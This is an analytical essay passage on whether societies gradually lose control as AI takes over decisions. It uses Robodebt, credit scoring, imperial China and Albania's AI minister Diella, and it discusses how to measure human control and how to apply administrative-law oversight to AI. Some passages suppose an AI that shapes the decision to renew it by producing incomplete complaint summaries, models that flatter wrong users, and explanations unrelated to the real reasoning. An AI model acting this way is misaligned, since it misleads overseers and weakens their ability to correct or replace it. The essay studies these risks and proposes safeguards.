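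The cases provide some evidence against the argument, because they suggest that institutions can correct one another. A court challenge ended Robodebt, and Germany's constitutional court blocked €60 billion of borrowing. But people ran those courts, so neither case can show what would happen if AI also did much of the judges' work.

### Slow organisations and self-interested leaders

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that high-stakes fields are slow to adopt AI because complex models are hard to test. They also expect badly controlled AI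 to make too many mistakes to be good business, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind.

Knight Capital supports the first view, since poor control of its software caused the firm itself enormous losses. Robodebt supports the second. Benefit recipients bore the false debts while the government booked the savings, so the government had little financial reason to improve its controls.

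Slow adoption is also a weaker answer than it appears, because the argument is about gradual loss. Credit scoring took 37 years to spread from the first commercial scorecards to mortgage lending. Everyone had plenty of time to object, and the decision still passed to software. Kapoor and colleagues seem to agree that time helps only if someone uses it, since they call existing institutions a source of stability but say those institutions need serious reform.

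Another reason to expect people to keep control is that leaders like power. Milton Friedman thought the Federal Reserve rejected his money rule because it would have made officials unimportant. Congress has repeatedly cancelled automatic cuts that were about to hurt groups its members cared about. On this view, leaders will hand AI the dull decisions and take back any that threaten them.

The record supports this, but the protection covers only leaders and the people they need to please. Congress helped air travellers within a week in 2013, while Australians on benefits waited years for a court to help them. If ordinary people lose influence because the state no longer needs their work or taxes, their position will be closer to that of the benefit recipients than that of the air travellers.

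Automation can also serve a ruler's own interests. A ruler's power depends on officials and soldiers who may take bribes, build up their own following or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems do none of this if the ruler can control them. Credit scoring is a mild precedent, because it gave head offices more control over their branches. Leaders who try to keep power may also fail. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

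In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi challenge how both sides frame the question. They reject the idea of a "post-human bureaucracy" and treat large AI models as a means of reorganising relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies were before them. This view directs attention to who gains from a hand-over, and it fits Robodebt, where the computer had no aims of its own. It is less reassuring about control, because portfolio insurance was also an arrangement among people and it helped to produce a crash that none of them wanted.

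### Four differences between a rule and an AI system

Anyone could look up the price of gold or work out a Taylor rule in advance, but people often cannot predict what a system that has learned from data will do in a new case, even if they can inspect its code. This makes AI a poor tool for commitment, because investors can't rely on a promise if they can't tell what it will mean in practice. That should slow some hand-overs, especially those meant to win trust. Once such a system is in place, though, the people it affects will find it harder to show that it went wrong. Claimants could expose Robodebt because averaging a year's income is simple arithmetic.

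AI compares more favourably with human judgement. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. A lender can run the same application through a model a thousand times, changing one fact at a time, which it can't do with a loan officer. But people can plan around rules they can read, as officials did when they moved a Pentagon payday by two days to get under a deficit target.

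A rule also does one job. When Congress repealed its formula for doctors' fees, the rest of Medicare went on as before, and the people who ran it could see what the formula had been doing. An AI agent might assess the claims, answer the complaints and write the annual review, so anyone who wanted to take back one of these tasks would depend on the agent for information about it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar contrast with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate.

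This breadth also has an advantage. Sahm's recession trigger did not distinguish new job-seekers from people who had been laid off, but a more general system could. It would be using something like judgement, though, and handing it the decision would resemble appointing an official more than adopting a rule, so the history of independent agencies is a more reliable guide to that kind of hand-over than the history of fixed rules.

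The loss of skills and staff more clearly supports the disempowerment argument. The Federal Reserve could drop its reserves target in 1982 because its committee still knew how to set interest rates. Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as officials had previously checked cases in a year, so checking every case the old way would have taken about fifty times as many staff.

The number of skilled staff can start to fall before a machine takes over their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to train fewer people for work that they think AI will soon do. Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers, 8 per cent of them leave each year, and it stops hiring five years before its software is ready. About 66 are left when the software starts, and about 43 five years later. If the software then fails, the office must find people able to train new caseworkers before it can replace those who left.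 An organisation could prevent this by keeping some cases for people to decide, but it would be paying for skills it hoped never to need, and a competitor might choose not to pay for them.

Finally, an AI system may influence the decision to keep it, for example by drafting the briefing that decision-makers read. Fixed rules could not do this, though some had powerful defenders. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) looks for precedents in imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang court used eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. These messengers gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them determine which problems he treated as urgent, without needing to forge anything or seize the throne.

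AI systems that search, rank and summarise documents are in a similar position. Suppose a minister must decide whether to renew the software that runs a benefits system, and the same software summarises 1,000 complaints about the system. If 50 of them describe wrongly refused payments and the summary mentions only two, the minister may renew the software in good faith. The software could have left out the others without trying to protect itself, perhaps only because it had learned that readers prefer short, reassuring summaries. Niu cites research in which language models agreed with users who were wrong.

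Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Such governments might hide failures better, or they might equally have fewer, and it is unclear from the figures which is true. Officials have hidden failures without AI too, as they did when they left legal advice about Robodebt in draft. A practical safeguard is to have people who do not rely on the system read a random sample of the original complaints.

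### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had previously been a digital assistant on the government's public services website. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that Rama put Diella in charge of overseeing public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", because it would be immune to bribes, threats and favouritism. According to Firstpost, the power to award contracts would pass from ministries to Diella "step-by-step", but the government did not disclose how much human oversight would remain.

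As in Porter's cases, distrust of officials led the government to offer an impersonal procedure. But people must still build the procedure, choose its criteria and enter the bids, and those who write an AI system's instructions can take bribes even though the system cannot. The agency that created Diella came under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the work of an investigative reporting network of that name. Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* and alleges that the virtual minister is a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation of the agency does not prove that anyone misused Diella itself.

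The actor Anila Bisha has also gone to court over Diella, saying the government used her image and voice for the AI minister without her consent (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). She told reporters that her contract covered only the website's assistant, and she asked the court to suspend the AI minister until it ruled. Tirana Times lists Rama among those she is suing.

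The promised transfer of power has been slow. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice from the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026 she said its use would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. The government was still preparing to use AI in tenders more than a year after Diella joined the cabinet.

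On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) describes Diella as helping businesses, which is a much smaller role than awarding contracts. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes it as overseeing the process and reducing costs. A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Rama also said procurement would have its own administration, which suggests he still expects to need officials.

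Albania is therefore weak evidence that governments are ready to hand important decisions to AI. So far it fits the view that organisations change slowly. But it does show that a leader can see political value in announcing such a hand-over, and can announce it long before anyone has explained who may overrule the machine.

### Measuring what people still decide

Announcements don't reliably show how much AI decides, so Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it. They would track the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision and its role in writing laws. It is hard to define what counts as human control. Suppose software handles 1,000 benefit claims, settling 600 alone and sending 400 to staff, who approve 380 unchanged and alter 20. The software decided 60% of the claims if staff approval counts as human control, and 98% if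 only alterations count.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that a person approved | 40% |
| Claims that a person changed | 2% |

An agency could truthfully report either figure. The 2 per cent might mean that the software is very accurate or that staff have stopped checking. Finding out which would take a separate review of the claims, including some of the 600 that nobody saw.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI can do open-ended research without help, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If the gap lasts, people should keep the open-ended work for longer. But many of the decisions in the historical cases, such as approving a loan or splitting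 up a share order, were routine and had measurable results. AI may be able to take over a great many of these even if it cannot yet write a publishable paper.

### Lessons from the law on agencies

If an AI system resembles an official more than a formula, the law that governs officials may be a better model than the design of monetary or budget rules. Caputo draws on American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Congress gives powers to agencies that know more than it does and might not pursue the aims it intended. Courts have to supervise experts whose work they only partly understand.

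They do this mainly in four ways. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. If Congress hands over a decision of major importance, it must say so clearly. Agencies must give their real reasons and consider all the evidence, and judges can check this even if they can't tell whether the decision was right. Before making a rule, an agency must usually publish its proposal and respond to public comments.

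In Albania, an instruction to choose the cheapest bid that meets published technical requirements would give auditors and losing bidders something to check, while "award contracts fairly" would be too vague. The system would also have to tell each losing bidder why its bid failed, and the public would have a chance to object to the criteria before the first tender.

Caputo's own examples are about supervising AI. A company might let an AI system propose the level of capability at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, as long as people set the aim and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. It might also let AI decide where to look for dangerous behaviour, with a person approving any large shift of resources. But people might keep some decisions, such as those about the most serious risks or autonomous AI in the military, entirely to themselves, or let AI make them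 only under close supervision.

The legal model has limits, and Caputo presents it as a starting point. American courts have very rarely struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle, so that requirement has restrained Congress less than its wording suggests. Requiring reasons works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision, and an AI system can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

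Scale is a harder problem. A court can spend months on one agency rule, but an AI system may make thousands of decisions in a day. Reviewers would have to examine samples and would probably use AI to help choose them, so they would also need a way to check that second system.
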